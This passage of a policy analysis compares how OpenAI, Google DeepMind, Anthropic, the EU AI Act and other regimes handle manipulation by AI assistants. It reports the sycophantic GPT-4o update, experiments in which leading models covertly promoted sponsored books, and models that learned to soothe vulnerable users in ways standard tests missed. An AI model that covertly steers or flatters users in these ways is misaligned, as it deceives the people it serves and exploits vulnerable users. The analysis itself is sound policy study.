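OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) commits the company not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or "undermining human autonomy". Under a second rule, on emotional reliance, the assistant should support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging isolation. This rule concerns how the assistant behaves, so an assistant could break it even if nobody had misused the assistant.

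Google DeepMind has set a capability threshold instead of a rule of conduct. The September 2025 wording, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, lists harmful manipulation under misuse, separately from misalignment. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory and links it to the company's study of covert goals. Reaching the threshold would be a reason for more safeguards, but a model below it could still manipulate an individual customer.

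All of these documents state what the companies intend, which is not evidence that the models comply. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update two months after a February 2025 edition of its Model Spec instructed the assistant not to be sycophantic.

Salvi and colleagues' experiments on concealed goals also give reason for doubt, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were among the models that covertly promoted sponsored books. The experiments are an imperfect test of either company's rules, since businesses may legitimately promote their own products and Anthropic published its constitution after releasing Opus 4.5. But they show that an ordinary instruction from an operator could get leading models to steer users covertly.

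### Warmth that nobody intended as a tactic

The rules differ most when nobody told the assistant to sell and training on customers' approval taught it to soothe them.

| Rule | Main deciding feature | Unintended warmth |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative technique, distorted decision and significant harm | Can be covered, with an exception for incidental behaviour |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Listed vulnerability, distorted behaviour and significant harm | Can be covered, but only for the listed groups |
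| California and New York | Simulated companionship | Generally allowed for adults, with the required notices and suicide protocols |
| China | Continuing emotional interaction | Probably covered, since the duties attach to the service |
| Anthropic | Accurate and relevant appeals, influence that Claude could comfortably disclose | Covered by the first test, but the second may miss it |
| OpenAI | Misuse, isolation and emotional reliance | Covered if it encourages isolation or reliance |
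| Google DeepMind | Capability that someone could misuse | Not covered by the misuse threshold |

The European Commission says in its guidelines that a system can deploy manipulative techniques without any human intending it to, for example because it learned them from its training data or found a way to game human feedback. The Commission cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues that proposed separating systematic manipulation from accidents. But a system whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

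The guidelines don't specify how regular a behaviour must be before it stops being incidental. A model that soothes only vulnerable users, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, has learned a consistent strategy, so its behaviour would be hard to call incidental. A slight tendency to reassure everyone is less clear. The provider's precautions are also hard to judge. After the GPT-4o episode, a company could hardly claim that training on approval posed no foreseeable risk. But standard tests did not detect the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, so a provider could run those tests, find nothing and believe it had done enough.

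Anthropic's disclosure test has a different weakness. An assistant that soothes people only out of habit may have no hidden aim that it would be uncomfortable disclosing. If asked why it recommended the five-year product, it might answer that it wanted to help the saver feel settled. As Anthropic points out, publishing the constitution helps people distinguish intended from unintended behaviour. An outsider could compare the reply with the rule on accurate and relevant appeals and conclude that the model had broken it, whatever explanation the model gave. But the saver would still need the operator to let her out of the product.
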